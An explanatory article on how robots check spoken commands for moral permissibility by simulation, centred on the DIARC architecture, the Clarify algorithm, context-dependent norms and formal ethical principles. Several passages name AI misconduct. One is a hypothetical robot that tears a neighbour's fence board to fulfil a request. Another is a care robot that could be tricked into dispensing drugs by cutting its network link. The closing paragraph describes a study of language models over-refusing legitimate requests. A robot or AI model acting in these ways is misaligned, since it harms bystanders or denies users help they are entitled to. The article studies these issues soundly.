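# How robots check commands for moral permissibility in simulation before acting, and where the check can fail

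## How a spoken command becomes an action, and where a robot can object

Some robots that take orders in ordinary speech check them against moral rules before acting. Software in the robot lists the actions an order could mean, simulates each one, and allows only those that break none of the rules. This work belongs partly to human-robot interaction and partly to machine ethics. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) describes one such procedure, built inside DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), a robot software architecture that comes mainly from Tufts University. To Jackson and Williams's knowledge, no other architecture at the time could both reason about moral rules and ask a person what an ambiguous order meant.

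Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, point out that few people would mind a robot refusing an order it is unable to carry out. Many are alarmed by refusals on other grounds, such as who gave the order or what harm would follow. Briggs and colleagues regard these refusals too as part of ordinary teamwork, because people rarely give each other complete instructions, and a "no" often reveals a misunderstanding.

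### From sound to action

Suppose someone says "Can you get the ball?" to a household robot that runs DIARC as Jackson and Williams set it up. A speech recogniser, Sphinx-4, first turns the sound into text. They chose Sphinx-4 because it was open source, convenient and accurate enough, but any other recogniser would also work.

A parser then turns the text into a logical formula. It looks up each word in a dictionary that gives the word's grammatical type and a fragment of logic for its meaning. The type determines how the word can combine with its neighbours. The parser joins entries in pairs until they form a tree for the whole utterance, combining their fragments of logic as it goes. The resulting formula also marks referring expressions, which are phrases such as "the ball" that refer to something in the world.

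Taken literally, the formula is still a yes-or-no question about the robot's abilities. The next stage, pragmatic inference, applies rules that link a type of utterance in a given setting to what the speaker probably intends. Here the rules produce a request, want(human, did(self, get(X))), where X is something the robot has not yet identified. The notation follows Jackson and Williams, who use it for a similar request about a box.

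Reference resolution works out which real object or person a phrase refers to. DIARC's algorithm searches through possible pairings of phrases with things, computing a probability for each and dropping those that fall below a threshold. It draws on separate stores of knowledge, such as one for what the cameras detect and another for the people around the robot, and it keeps recently mentioned things quickly accessible. If the speaker mentions an object the robot has never detected, the algorithm can create a placeholder and attach it to the real object later.

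If only one ball fits, the formula is complete and goes to the goal manager, which adopts goals, finds actions to reach them and applies the moral rules. The goal manager looks for a stored action, or a sequence of actions, that ends with the robot having the ball. If it predicts no forbidden action or state along the way, the robot starts, or waits until a more urgent task is over. If the robot still runs into a forbidden action or state partway through, it abandons the sequence.

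The moral rules therefore apply to whatever formula the earlier stages produce. If the recogniser mishears "ball" as "bowl", the goal manager judges the wrong action, though it may judge that action correctly.

Many newer systems give the early stages to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama 3 rewrites the order in a standard form, and a grammar-based parser then checks its structure. For a "Bringing" action, the parser allows seven elements, including the thing to bring, the person who benefits and the place the thing comes from. Output that fails to parse goes back to the model for correction. The parser checks only form, so an order to bring someone else's wallet could pass. *Using Natural Language for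 Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which the language model translates between speech and symbols, while a separate reasoning program with its own memory for facts, experiences and skills controls the robot.

Other designs rely more on learned models. The robot in *From Language to Action* (2026), an arm on a moving base in a simulated household, uses a language model as its central reasoner. The paper warns that ambiguous instructions can lead such agents to handle the wrong object. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) joins DIARC to OpenVLA, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. DIARC passes the user's command to OpenVLA and gets back symbols, translated from OpenVLA's internal activity, for its store of beliefs. A check like DIARC's depends on this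 kind of translation because its rules are about symbols, while OpenVLA's output is only numbers that drive the arm.

### The terms of the check

Jackson and Williams demonstrate their procedure with a simulated robot and five objects: a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. The robot can get objects and destroy them. Its rules forbid it to destroy any object or to end up with the fragile vase, perhaps because it might break the vase while getting it.

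"Get the mug" is clear here because the room holds only one mug. "Get the notebook" has referential ambiguity, meaning that a phrase fits more than one object or person. Each specific action the order could mean, getting the red notebook or getting the green one, is a candidate interpretation, or reading. To find out which the speaker meant, the robot can make a clarification request, such as "the red one or the green one?" Earlier systems asked as soon as reference resolution found two possible referents, before any moral reasoning, so if told to destroy "the notebook", they would have asked which one. Jackson and Williams designed an algorithm that checks whether each reading is morally permissible before the robot asks for clarification.

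The test relies on the pre-conditions and post-conditions stored in the robot's memory for each action. A pre-condition must be true before the action can start. For getting the mug, one might be that the robot's hand is empty. A post-condition is what the software assumes is true once the action is done, in this case that the robot has the mug.

A forbidden action is one that the robot must never perform, such as destroying any object in this room. A forbidden state is a condition of the world that the robot must never bring about. The robot is generally allowed to get things, so the rule about the fragile vase forbids the state of having got it. In 2014, Scheutz and Malle reported in *Think and Do the Right Thing* that they had first given DIARC's action component a set of impermissible actions, which it checked against every step of a stored routine, and had then added a set of impermissible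 states. They added the states because, for a care robot, it is easier to name the state of a dehydrated patient than to list every action or omission that could lead to it. But the software then has to work out whether a state that looks harmless implies a forbidden one, and without a limit that reasoning might never finish.

A reading is permissible if the robot can achieve it without any action or state that its rules forbid. It is feasible if the robot can achieve it with the actions it knows, given what it believes about the world. A reading can be one without the other. For example, a robot may have a routine for destroying mugs but a rule against using it. Fetching the green notebook from a locked cupboard breaks no rule in the demonstration, but a robot with no routine for opening locks can't do it.

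### Five questions before accepting

Permissibility and feasibility leave out some ordinary reasons for declining, such as being busy or owing the speaker nothing. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, drew up a fuller set for DIARC. They began from research on conversation that separates understanding a proposal from accepting it: a listener can grasp that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request and still not agree to it. Acceptance is appropriate only under certain conditions, which they wrote as five questions for the robot to answer about any directive. "Get the ball" could fail on each of them:

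1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? It doesn't if no stored action or plan ends with the robot having got the ball.
2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it now, and is it normally able? A robot with a broken arm fails the first half. If the ball is too heavy for the arm even in good repair, it fails both.
3. Goal priority and timing: can the robot do it right now? It can't while it is helping someone down the stairs.
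4. Social role and obligation: does the robot's role oblige it to do this? A passer-by who calls through the window has no claim on the household's robot.
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate a norm, that is, a rule of conduct that a community shares? It would if the ball belonged to the child next door, who was playing with it.

The last two questions on the list are hard to separate. Briggs and colleagues give three examples of failure under social role and obligation. A robot follows a stranger who asks it to. A care-home robot follows a resident to her room when its duty was to stay in the common area. A contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The third looks at least as much like a breach of a norm about property. The contractor's request was innocent, and the robot went wrong in how it fulfilled it, so the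 check has to examine the robot's plan because checking the wording of the command would have found nothing.

Briggs and Scheutz combined the last two questions in one rule of inference:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to achieve φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation depends on roles, so a supervisor's wish creates one for ordinary goals, but certain reserved goals require an administrator's wish. In the paper's example, permission to leave φ undone comes from danger. If φ might harm any agent, including the robot, every agent may decline it. This is weaker than a prohibition because it allows the robot to refuse an unsafe order without forbidding it to obey. When the robot has this permission, the software doesn't adopt the goal.

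In their demonstration, the same command failed at two different points in the process. A small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface when a person told it to walk forward. The goal manager accepted the goal and started the walking routine, which began by reading the sonar sensors. They detected no support ahead, so the goal failed. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the belief that support was missing, so the rule about danger stopped the goal before any routine began. The first objection depended on the sensor check built into the walking routine. A robot that simulates the order beforehand may catch the problem before it starts any routine, if the simulation includes the problem.

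### Three things a robot can simulate

DIARC simulates the stated effects of actions. Its goal manager makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and of the state of the world. In that copy, it checks that the action is not forbidden, that none of its post-conditions is a forbidden state and that its pre-conditions hold. It then assumes that the action succeeds and, for instance, that the robot doesn't fall over. Jackson and Williams call this a simulation of causal reasoning, as opposed to a physics simulation.

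A physics simulation computes how bodies would move and collide if the robot acted. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) contrast their robots, which predict the effects of actions by internal simulation, with existing frameworks for robot ethics, which verify statements of logic.

The third possibility is to simulate a copy of the whole robot. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) proposes a simulator that contains the robot's surroundings and a model of its sensors and motors. The model is connected to the same control program that runs the real robot, so the simulated robot reacts as the real one would. Winfield uses the term "consequence engine" for a mechanism that estimates the consequences of actions in this way. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu) adds an ethical rule for choosing among the actions.

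The three can differ on the same order. For example, someone might ask for the plastic vase when it stands right beside the fragile one, which the rules forbid breaking.

- A simulation of stated effects approves, because the post-conditions of getting the plastic vase don't mention its neighbour.
- A simulation of physical motion along the planned path objects, because the arm would sweep the fragile vase off the table.
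- A simulation with a copy of the whole robot may approve after all, because the control program would detect the fragile vase and steer the arm around it.

The two approaches also differ in what a designer must specify in advance. Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused to move forward at the edge because they had given it an explicit rule that doing so with no support ahead might harm it. In one of Winfield's examples, a robot approaches a hole and the simulator records the predicted fall as a collision with the bottom, so a general rule against collisions also covers holes. But a physics simulation would not account for ownership. It would score carrying off the neighbour's plank the same as carrying one from the contractor's own pile, because the robot moves the same way in both cases.

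## The checking procedure, step by step

Jackson and Williams's algorithm, Clarify, chooses the robot's reply to an ambiguous order. They published it as a preprint in 2020 and again in the 2022 journal article, which describes the simulation more fully. A robot that asks "Which notebook should I destroy?" implies that it would destroy one of them, even if it would refuse whichever one the person named. Clarify avoids this by simulating every reading of the order before the robot replies.

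### Sorting the readings

Clarify takes two inputs, the speaker s and the set I of readings that reference resolution has produced. The set must contain more than one reading. For the order "Could you please point to the box?", the software drops the part of the formula about what the human wants, keeps did(self, pointTo(X)) and replaces X with each box it could refer to. In a room with two boxes, the set I contains did(self, pointTo(box1)) and did(self, pointTo(box2)).

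The algorithm sets up three empty lists. A is for acceptable readings, meaning those that are both permissible and feasible. Ã (A with a tilde) is for the other readings, and R is for the reasons they failed. It then takes the readings one at a time:

1. It copies the robot's knowledge and the state of the world.
2. It simulates the reading inside the copy and collects any reasons for failure.
3. If there are no reasons, it adds the reading to A.
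4. If there are any, it adds the reading to Ã and the reasons to R.

Each reading needs a fresh copy because the simulation changes the copy it runs in. Suppose the robot needs an empty hand to get a notebook. After it picks up the green notebook, its simulated hand is full. If it then simulated getting the red notebook in the same copy, that reading would fail, even though the robot's real hand is still empty.

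Jackson and Williams give four examples of reasons for failure: the action is forbidden, the plan needs a forbidden state, the robot doesn't know how to do what the person asked, or the surroundings don't meet some requirement of the action. Clarify puts all of these in the same list, so when it chooses a reply, it treats a reading that the robot must not carry out the same way as one that it can't carry out. The two cases differ only in how an explanation is worded.

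The pseudocode is slightly imprecise about how reasons match up with readings. It adds reasons to R with the set union symbol, but a set holds only one copy of each member. Destroying the green notebook and destroying the red one fail for the same reason, so a set would contain one reason for two readings. When the algorithm later paired reasons with readings, one notebook would go without an explanation. In the demonstration the robot explains both, so R must work as an ordinary list that allows repeats. Jackson and Williams's comments in the pseudocode also call it a list.

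### What happens inside the copy

Most of the checking happens in the simulation, which takes up one line of the pseudocode. DIARC's goal manager first searches the robot's stored actions for one, or a sequence, that would carry out that reading of the command. According to *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020), the software can look up an action by name, such as "walk" with the setting "forward", or by its post-condition, the result it produces, such as the robot holding a cup. If the search finds nothing, the robot doesn't know how to do what the person asked.

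If the search finds an action, the simulation checks for forbidden actions, forbidden states and unmet pre-conditions. If the action passes, the simulation treats its post-conditions as true in the copy, so later actions in the sequence can rely on them. For a notebook in the next room, the robot might simulate driving there and then picking the notebook up. Picking it up requires the robot to be next to it, and the simulated drive meets that condition in the copy even though the real robot hasn't moved.

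Tufts HRI Lab's *Package edu.tufts.hrilab.action*, a page of DIARC's software documentation, lists three ways to check whether a state holds. The robot can observe it, infer it from stored beliefs, or, by default, try to observe it and fall back on its beliefs. Observation can't confirm a change made by a simulated plan, because the cameras still show the room as it was before the plan began.

A dancing action that Frasca and colleagues wrote for a small humanoid robot shows how much a causal simulation assumes. The action's pre-conditions are that the robot's arms are down and its head is straight. The robot then raises and lowers its arms and looks around in a sequence of seven steps, and the post-condition is that it has danced. The action also has an operating condition, which is that the robot must be standing the whole time. As Jackson and Williams describe the simulation, it would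 check the arms and head and then assume that the dance succeeded, without testing whether the robot would stay standing through all seven steps of the real performance.

DIARC can also estimate how likely an action is to succeed. Frasca and colleagues give the dance a success probability of 0.9. For a new action made of several steps, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so seven steps that each work 95% of the time have about a 70% chance of all succeeding. A new action with only one basic operation starts at 0.5. Clarify doesn't use these probabilities. It checks only whether a reading has a reason for failure, so a reading with a 50% chance of success passes as easily as one with a 99% chance.

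The moral rules come from an existing DIARC component. In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) called it a first attempt that could detect "(some)" norm violations. Clarify can't flag any violation that this component misses.

### Choosing the reply

When the loop ends, the reply depends on how many readings are in A.

If A is empty, the software builds a statement of the form cannot(reading, because(reason)) for each rejected reading and joins the statements with "and". The robot presents the result as what it believes, then waits. Jackson and Williams regard this explanation as an implicit request for clarification, since it invites the person to rephrase the order or give a different one. The component that Scheutz and colleagues described could also consult a separate ethical reasoner when every available action broke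 a norm. Clarify has no such step, so the robot explains itself and does nothing, even if doing nothing would also break a norm.

If A contains exactly one reading, the robot announces that it assumes the person meant that one. The software submits the reading to the goal manager as a goal without waiting for an answer.

If A contains several readings, the robot asks which one the person meant. The question leaves out the rejected readings, so it can't imply that the robot might carry one of them out. The pseudocode ends there, and the person's answer presumably goes through the whole process as a new utterance.

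### The notebooks and the vases

In Jackson and Williams's demonstration room, none of the five objects stands out physically or in the conversation, so a phrase that fits two of them fits both equally well.

For simplicity, Jackson and Williams used a simulated robot in the demonstration. They add that a real robot able to get objects, such as the Willow Garage PR2, would have physically performed the actions. The demonstration therefore shows which reply and goal the software chooses, but not how well a robot arm would carry out the actions.

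"Get the notebook" could refer to the green notebook or the red one. Neither reading involves a forbidden action or state, and the robot can get either notebook, so both readings go into A. The robot then asks which notebook the person means. An earlier system would have asked much the same question, but without simulating anything first.

"Destroy the notebook" also has two readings, and both fail because destroying is a forbidden action. The robot replies, "I believe that I cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action", and gives the same reason for the red one. It takes no action and waits for the person. The robot responds to "Destroy the vase" with an equivalent reply about the two vases.

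"Get the vase" is the only one of these orders with both an acceptable and an unacceptable reading. The robot finds nothing wrong when it simulates getting the plastic vase, so it puts that reading into A. Getting the fragile vase, object3, has the post-condition did(self, get(object3)), which is the state the rules forbid. The robot puts that reading into Ã, with the forbidden state as the reason. With one acceptable reading left, the robot announces, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds that it can't get the fragile one "because it requires a forbidden state", and starts to get the plastic one.

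The pseudocode doesn't include that added explanation. It has the robot state only its assumption when one reading is left, and build explanations only when A is empty. The demonstrated version is better for the person, who learns why the robot passed over the other vase. If the robot stated only its assumption, someone who wanted the fragile vase would have to guess whether it had misheard them.

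Someone could be left guessing in the same way when several readings of a command are acceptable. If there were also a metal vase that the robot was free to get, the robot would use Clarify to ask about the plastic and metal vases, without mentioning the fragile one. The demonstration has no such case because none of its phrases fits more than two objects.

The explanations are also repetitive. Jackson and Williams suggest that when the rules forbid a whole type of action, the robot could say so once. That would work for "destroy the notebook" in this room, but it would misstate the rules where an action is forbidden only for some objects or in some places, as with a robot that may hit a baseball but not a person. Jackson's dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), considers how general a refusal should be when someone tells a robot to knock over a computer. "I cannot knock over either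 of these two computers" is too narrow and "I cannot damage things" is too broad. Jackson finds "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" more natural. Clarify cannot produce that middle version because it attaches each reason to one reading and does not identify what the rejected readings have in common.

### Commands with only one reading

"Get the mug" and "destroy the mug" each have only one interpretation, so they skip Clarify and go to the goal manager, which applies the same rules. In the demonstration, the robot answers "Okay" to "Get the mug" and gets it. When told "Destroy the mug", it says, "I cannot destroy the mug because destroy is forbidden action."

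According to Frasca and colleagues, the goal manager starts on a goal by choosing a sequence of actions and arranging them in a tree. If a step is itself a routine, its steps go below it in the tree, and so on down to basic operations. Before each step, the goal manager checks whether the pre-conditions hold in the current state of the world and whether the step would lead to a forbidden state. While the step runs, it monitors the operating conditions. Afterwards it verifies that the post-conditions hold, which may require another action, such as looking to see whether the robot is holding the mug.

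According to Tufts HRI Lab's *Class ExecutionManager* documentation page, the function that starts a goal checks its "action/state constraints", and another function can return logical statements describing why a goal failed. The page also lists settings for whether a run is a simulation, whether the robot should execute the actions and whether it should observe their conditions.

A reading that has passed Clarify still goes through the checks during execution. This is necessary because the pseudocode submits only the reading to the goal manager, not the sequence of actions that passed the simulation. If the robot knows two ways to get the plastic vase, it might simulate one and then carry out the other. The goal manager would then have to catch any forbidden state on the second route during execution. The room can also change if there is a delay between the simulation and the action.

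### Acting without confirmation

Jackson and Williams considered having the robot confirm its assumption when only one reading is left. It would ask, "Do you want me to get the plastic vase?", explain why it couldn't get the fragile one, and wait for an answer. They rejected this because it would probably make the robot slower and more of a burden to people acting in good faith, who probably meant the permissible reading.

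They acknowledge that not everyone acts in good faith. Even children have spontaneously abused robots, and such abuse could include malicious orders. But in their view, trusting the speaker here can't lead the robot to accept a forbidden order, because it has already checked the only reading it might act on. This argument holds only if the rules and the simulation have caught everything that matters.

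The robot may still do something harmless that the person didn't want. Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who means a third vase that the robot can't see. They don't think the mistake is very serious, since the robot has already checked the action it takes. They add that it would have taken the same action if the rejected vase hadn't been there. With only the plastic vase in view, "the vase" would have seemed unambiguous, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

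Their defence is weaker when the person wanted the fragile vase. The words fit both vases equally well, and someone who has never heard of the rule has no reason to avoid the fragile one, so they might want it about half the time. The robot would then bring the wrong vase to someone acting in good faith.

The announcement gives that person a chance to object. Tufts HRI Lab's *Class GoalManagerComponent* documents functions for cancelling or suspending a goal already under way, so a robot could stop if the person spoke up in time. In effect, the robot treats silence as a yes. That seems reasonable for a plastic vase, which it can easily put back, but less so for handing over medicine. Jackson and Williams say confirmation may be appropriate where a wrong assumption could be extremely costly or damaging.

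Jackson and Williams point out that when an order has tens of impermissible readings and only one permissible one, it may make less sense to assume that the speaker meant the permissible one. For example, if a room held nineteen forbidden vases and one permitted vase, someone who didn't know the rule and was equally likely to want any of them would want the permitted one only 5% of the time. Clarify would still treat the permitted vase as the intended one, just as it would if there were only two vases. Jackson and Williams list this among the cases their method doesn't yet handle.

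Assuming good faith also gives the robot little reason to rule out a reading that it can't carry out. If the red notebook is on a shelf the robot can't reach, "Get the notebook" has one acceptable reading, and the robot sets off for the green one. But people often don't know what a robot can reach, so someone acting in good faith could still want the red one. Jackson and Williams believe that checking feasibility will speed up shared tasks and make robots seem more competent, but it may do neither if the robot keeps coming back with the wrong notebook. Since R records why each reading failed, a designer could have the robot act at once when the rules excluded the other readings, and ask first when it was only unable to carry them out.

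There is no direct evidence on which design people prefer. Jackson and Williams's experiment with human participants used an order with no acceptable reading, so it didn't test the robot's behaviour when one acceptable reading remains.

### Orders that are too vague, and other kinds of ambiguity

Clarify runs one simulation for each reading of a command. Jackson and Williams give the example "Take the thing to the place." With ten movable things and ten places to put them, this command has a hundred readings, and they expect that a complex environment could produce thousands. Simulating them all might take too much computation, and a question that listed them all would be far too long.

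Jackson and Williams discuss several alternatives. The robot could say it doesn't understand and ask the person to be more specific, but that gives no hint about what went wrong, and the person presumably thought the order was clear. It could mention two or three of the likeliest readings and ask whether the person meant something else, though it would still need to simulate those few first. Or it could name the phrases it couldn't resolve, such as "the thing" and "the place", which would need no simulation. They suggest using Clarify when a phrase has only a handful of likely referents and this less precise question when it has too many.

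That last option could bring back the problem that Clarify was meant to solve. If someone told the robot to destroy "the thing" and it asked only what "the thing" was, it would again seem willing to destroy something. The goal manager could avoid this by first checking whether the action is forbidden for every object, as destroying is in the demonstration. This would take one check, regardless of how many objects were in the room.

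Clarify also doesn't yet robustly handle the opposite case, in which a phrase has no plausible referent. Jackson and Williams think that in many of these cases, deciding what the robot should do is harder than programming it to do that, and they call for studies with people to find out what it should do.

Clarify deals only with referential ambiguity, but an order can be unclear in other ways. "Can you punch Shaun?" could be a request or a question about the robot's abilities, and a speech recogniser could confuse "brake" with "break". Jackson and Williams say their approach would handle such cases automatically if the earlier components passed on every plausible interpretation instead of only the best one. For "brake" and "break", the robot could then simulate both actions and reject the one its rules forbid.

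## What makes an action forbidden: lists, contexts and ethical principles

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that robots will need more than the two moral rules in their demonstration to work across human society. They want robots to learn norms that depend on context, and to follow different norms in different roles, such as waiter and babysitter.

### Where a flat list is too coarse

A flat list names forbidden actions and states without any conditions. For example, a robot that plays ball games with children has to hit balls but must not hit people. If the list forbids "hit", the robot can't play, but if it doesn't, nothing in the list stops the robot from hitting a child.

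A designer could instead use the list of forbidden states, as Jackson and Williams did for the fragile vase, and forbid the state of having hit a particular person. But their entry covers only one object, so a second fragile vase would need its own entry, as would every child who joined the game. A rule against hitting any person would cover newcomers, as long as the robot recognised them as people.

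Shouting is harder to handle because there may be no object to name. Jackson, Li and colleagues point out in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* that people may shout on a beach but not in a library. Until their work, DIARC's goal manager applied every prohibition everywhere. Scheutz and Malle had designed the software in 2014 so that each routine could start with its own set of forbidden actions to suit the context, but the robot still needed a way to tell from its sensors which context it was in.

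In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They asked people what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. This research was preliminary, and the question may have inflated the figure, because someone describing a library will probably mention being quiet but not think to add that one shouldn't hit anybody.

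### Rules that depend on the place

Jackson and colleagues' 2021 system connects DIARC to a place recogniser and a task planner. The robot carries a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light and produces a 3D point cloud. The recogniser divides the cloud into small blocks and extracts several kinds of features from each. It has learned from training which blocks and features best identify a place, and it outputs a label such as "corridor". LiDAR works in dim light and covers the robot's whole surroundings, so a person standing in front of the robot doesn't block its entire view.

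Whenever the robot gets a new goal, the goal manager sends the planner that goal and the current place, written as a fact such as in(corridor). The planner also has a list of the robot's available actions and the objects it knows about. People write the norms in advance in the form

C ⇒ op(x)

where C is a context, x is a set of states or actions, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". The planner turns a prohibition into a constraint on every step k of the plan:

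∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)

Under a prohibition, the forbidden thing must never be true at a step where the context holds, and under an obligation, the required thing must be true at every such step.

The planner combines these constraints, the goal, and the actions' preconditions and effects into one logical formula. It searches for a sequence of actions that makes the formula true, so any plan it finds already obeys the norms. If no such sequence exists, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of requirements that can't all be met together. The core shows whether a norm was part of the conflict.

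Jackson and colleagues ran their test with a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms, in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom in a university building. In each place, a person told the robot to report the occupants. To do this, the robot first had to make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. The only norm was that the robot must not take pictures in the washroom.

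In the other three places, the planner returned the three steps in order. In the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. Planning ahead matters because the first step, making a noise, breaks no rule. A robot that checked only its next action would have disturbed everyone in the washroom before finding that it couldn't finish the task.

The robot didn't carry out any of these plans. Jackson and colleagues recorded the LiDAR data beforehand and played it back to avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had not yet written the software to turn the planner's output into routines that DIARC could run, or to turn the core into a spoken refusal. The test used only one norm and four places. It shows that the parts can work together, but gives little evidence of how the system would handle hundreds of norms or a place it recognised wrongly.

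The washroom norm also shows how a formal rule can fail to serve its purpose, which here is to protect the privacy of the people in the picture. Its code forbids any state in which the robot has taken a picture and is in the washroom. Read literally, this would allow a robot in the corridor to photograph the washroom through an open door, because the code refers only to where the robot is. It could also rule out a single plan in which the robot took a picture in the lab and later entered the washroom, because "has taken a picture" would still be true.

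Place is only one part of context. Malle and colleagues also list the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role. A lecture and a party can happen in the same room, and a system that identifies only the room would apply the same norms to both. Malle and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem by keeping a robot in a limited setting, such as a nursing home, and giving it a list of reliable signs of each situation it is likely to encounter there.

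### Judging a whole plan by an ethical principle

Another approach is to give the software a general ethical principle and have it work out which plans the principle permits. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, did this for several principles from moral philosophy. They judge whole plans because a step that looks bad on its own may be necessary for something better. For example, emptying a cupboard onto the floor makes a kitchen messier for a while, but a robot may have to do it to clean the shelves.

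Their model contains a starting state, a goal, the actions available to the robot, and events that happen by themselves at set times. A function u assigns a number to every action and every fact. The number is negative for something morally bad, zero for something neutral and positive for something good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that are true in it. For a plan with actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ that ends in state sₙ, they define six principles:

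- **Deontology** permits the plan if no action in it is bad in itself, so u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action.
- **Utilitarianism** permits it if no reachable state is better than the final one, so u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.
- **Do no harm** permits it if every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the robot skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination.
- **The Asimovian principle**, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, permits it if no other plan could have avoided any of the bad facts in the final state.
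- **Do no instrumental harm** permits it if no bad fact in the final state was a means to the goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave part of the goal unachieved.
- **Double effect** permits it if it passes deontology and do no instrumental harm, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive value overall.

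Lindner and colleagues apply these principles to two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the goal is to save them. In the first version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. Each plan consists of a single action.

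In the model, the five people are worth 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man is worth 1 or −1. Pulling the lever therefore leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. The totals are the same in the footbridge case. Lindner and colleagues give pulling the lever a value of 0 because it is a neutral action, but they give pushing someone −1 because they assume it is bad in itself.

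| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
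| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |

Utilitarianism permits pushing the man off the bridge because 4 is the best total available, while deontology rules it out because the action itself has a negative value. The do-no-harm principle rules out even pulling the lever, since the man on the side track would have lived if nobody had pulled it. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits the lever but not the push, because the five would be safe even if the man on the side track survived, but the trolley would kill them if the man on the bridge never landed on the track.

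The Asimovian principle leaves no permissible option in either case. Even doing nothing is impermissible, because the robot could have saved the five. A robot following this principle would need another rule for choosing between impermissible options.

The verdicts also depend on the numbers the modeller chose. If pushing had been given a value of 0, deontology would have permitted it, but double effect would still have ruled it out because the man's death is a means to the goal. In effect, the deontological check is another form of DIARC's list of forbidden actions, and someone still has to decide what goes on that list.

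The last column of the table shows how long each check can take in the worst case. For deontology, the software reads through the plan once, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to consider every combination of actions that the robot could skip. Checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because two actions may each be enough to cause the same harm, which would still happen if the robot skipped only one of them. A plan with three actions has eight combinations, and a plan with twenty has more than a million.

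If a problem is "co-NP-complete", no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking the "do no harm" principle is this hard by showing that a fast check would also solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem for which no fast general method is known. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder. To apply the utilitarian or Asimovian principle, the software has to consider what any possible plan could achieve, as well as variations on the given plan.

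These results favour simple rules for a robot that has to answer while someone is waiting, though short household plans may be manageable under any of the principles. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* covers only the computation needed to check a plan once the values have been assigned. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cautions that the results don't prove deontology is a more efficient moral theory. It also points out that following rules well can require recognising the situation and what would count as an adequate response, both of which are hard.

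Formal principles can also give reasons for a verdict. In an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), a plan fails the deontological test because it includes lying, and the software identifies "lying is bad" as the reason. Under the do-no-harm principle, the reason would instead have to be a harm that the plan caused.

### When breaking a rule is right

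A robot can apply a rule correctly and still do the wrong thing. Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but it can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down.

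A robot caring for someone in pain may have a duty to give a painkiller but also a rule against giving medication without permission. If that rule is on a flat list of forbidden actions, the robot refuses and the person stays in pain. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Since the robot can't get permission, it has no duty to get it, and it may set aside the rule requiring permission. This principle is risky to apply generally, because anyone who wanted the robot to hand out drugs could disconnect it from the network so that it couldn't ask for permission.

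Malle and colleagues propose that the robot compare how strongly the community demands each norm. People distinguish between things that are "frowned upon" and things that are "forbidden", so the proposal uses a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. When every option breaks some norm, the robot chooses the one with the least serious violations in total. A flat list can't support this comparison because all its entries count equally. But the strengths have to be drawn from communities, which agree on some norms far more than on others. In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, agreement on the eight most common norms for each scene ranged from 21% to 94%.

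A rule may also be unjust, or come from someone with no authority to make it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how language models respond when a user wants help getting round such a rule. A language model wrote 1,290 requests for help of 50 to 200 words each. Some concerned sound rules and served as controls. In the others, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was bad in itself, was unfairly applied, or was valid but had a justified exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, schools and families. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could have defended the rule.

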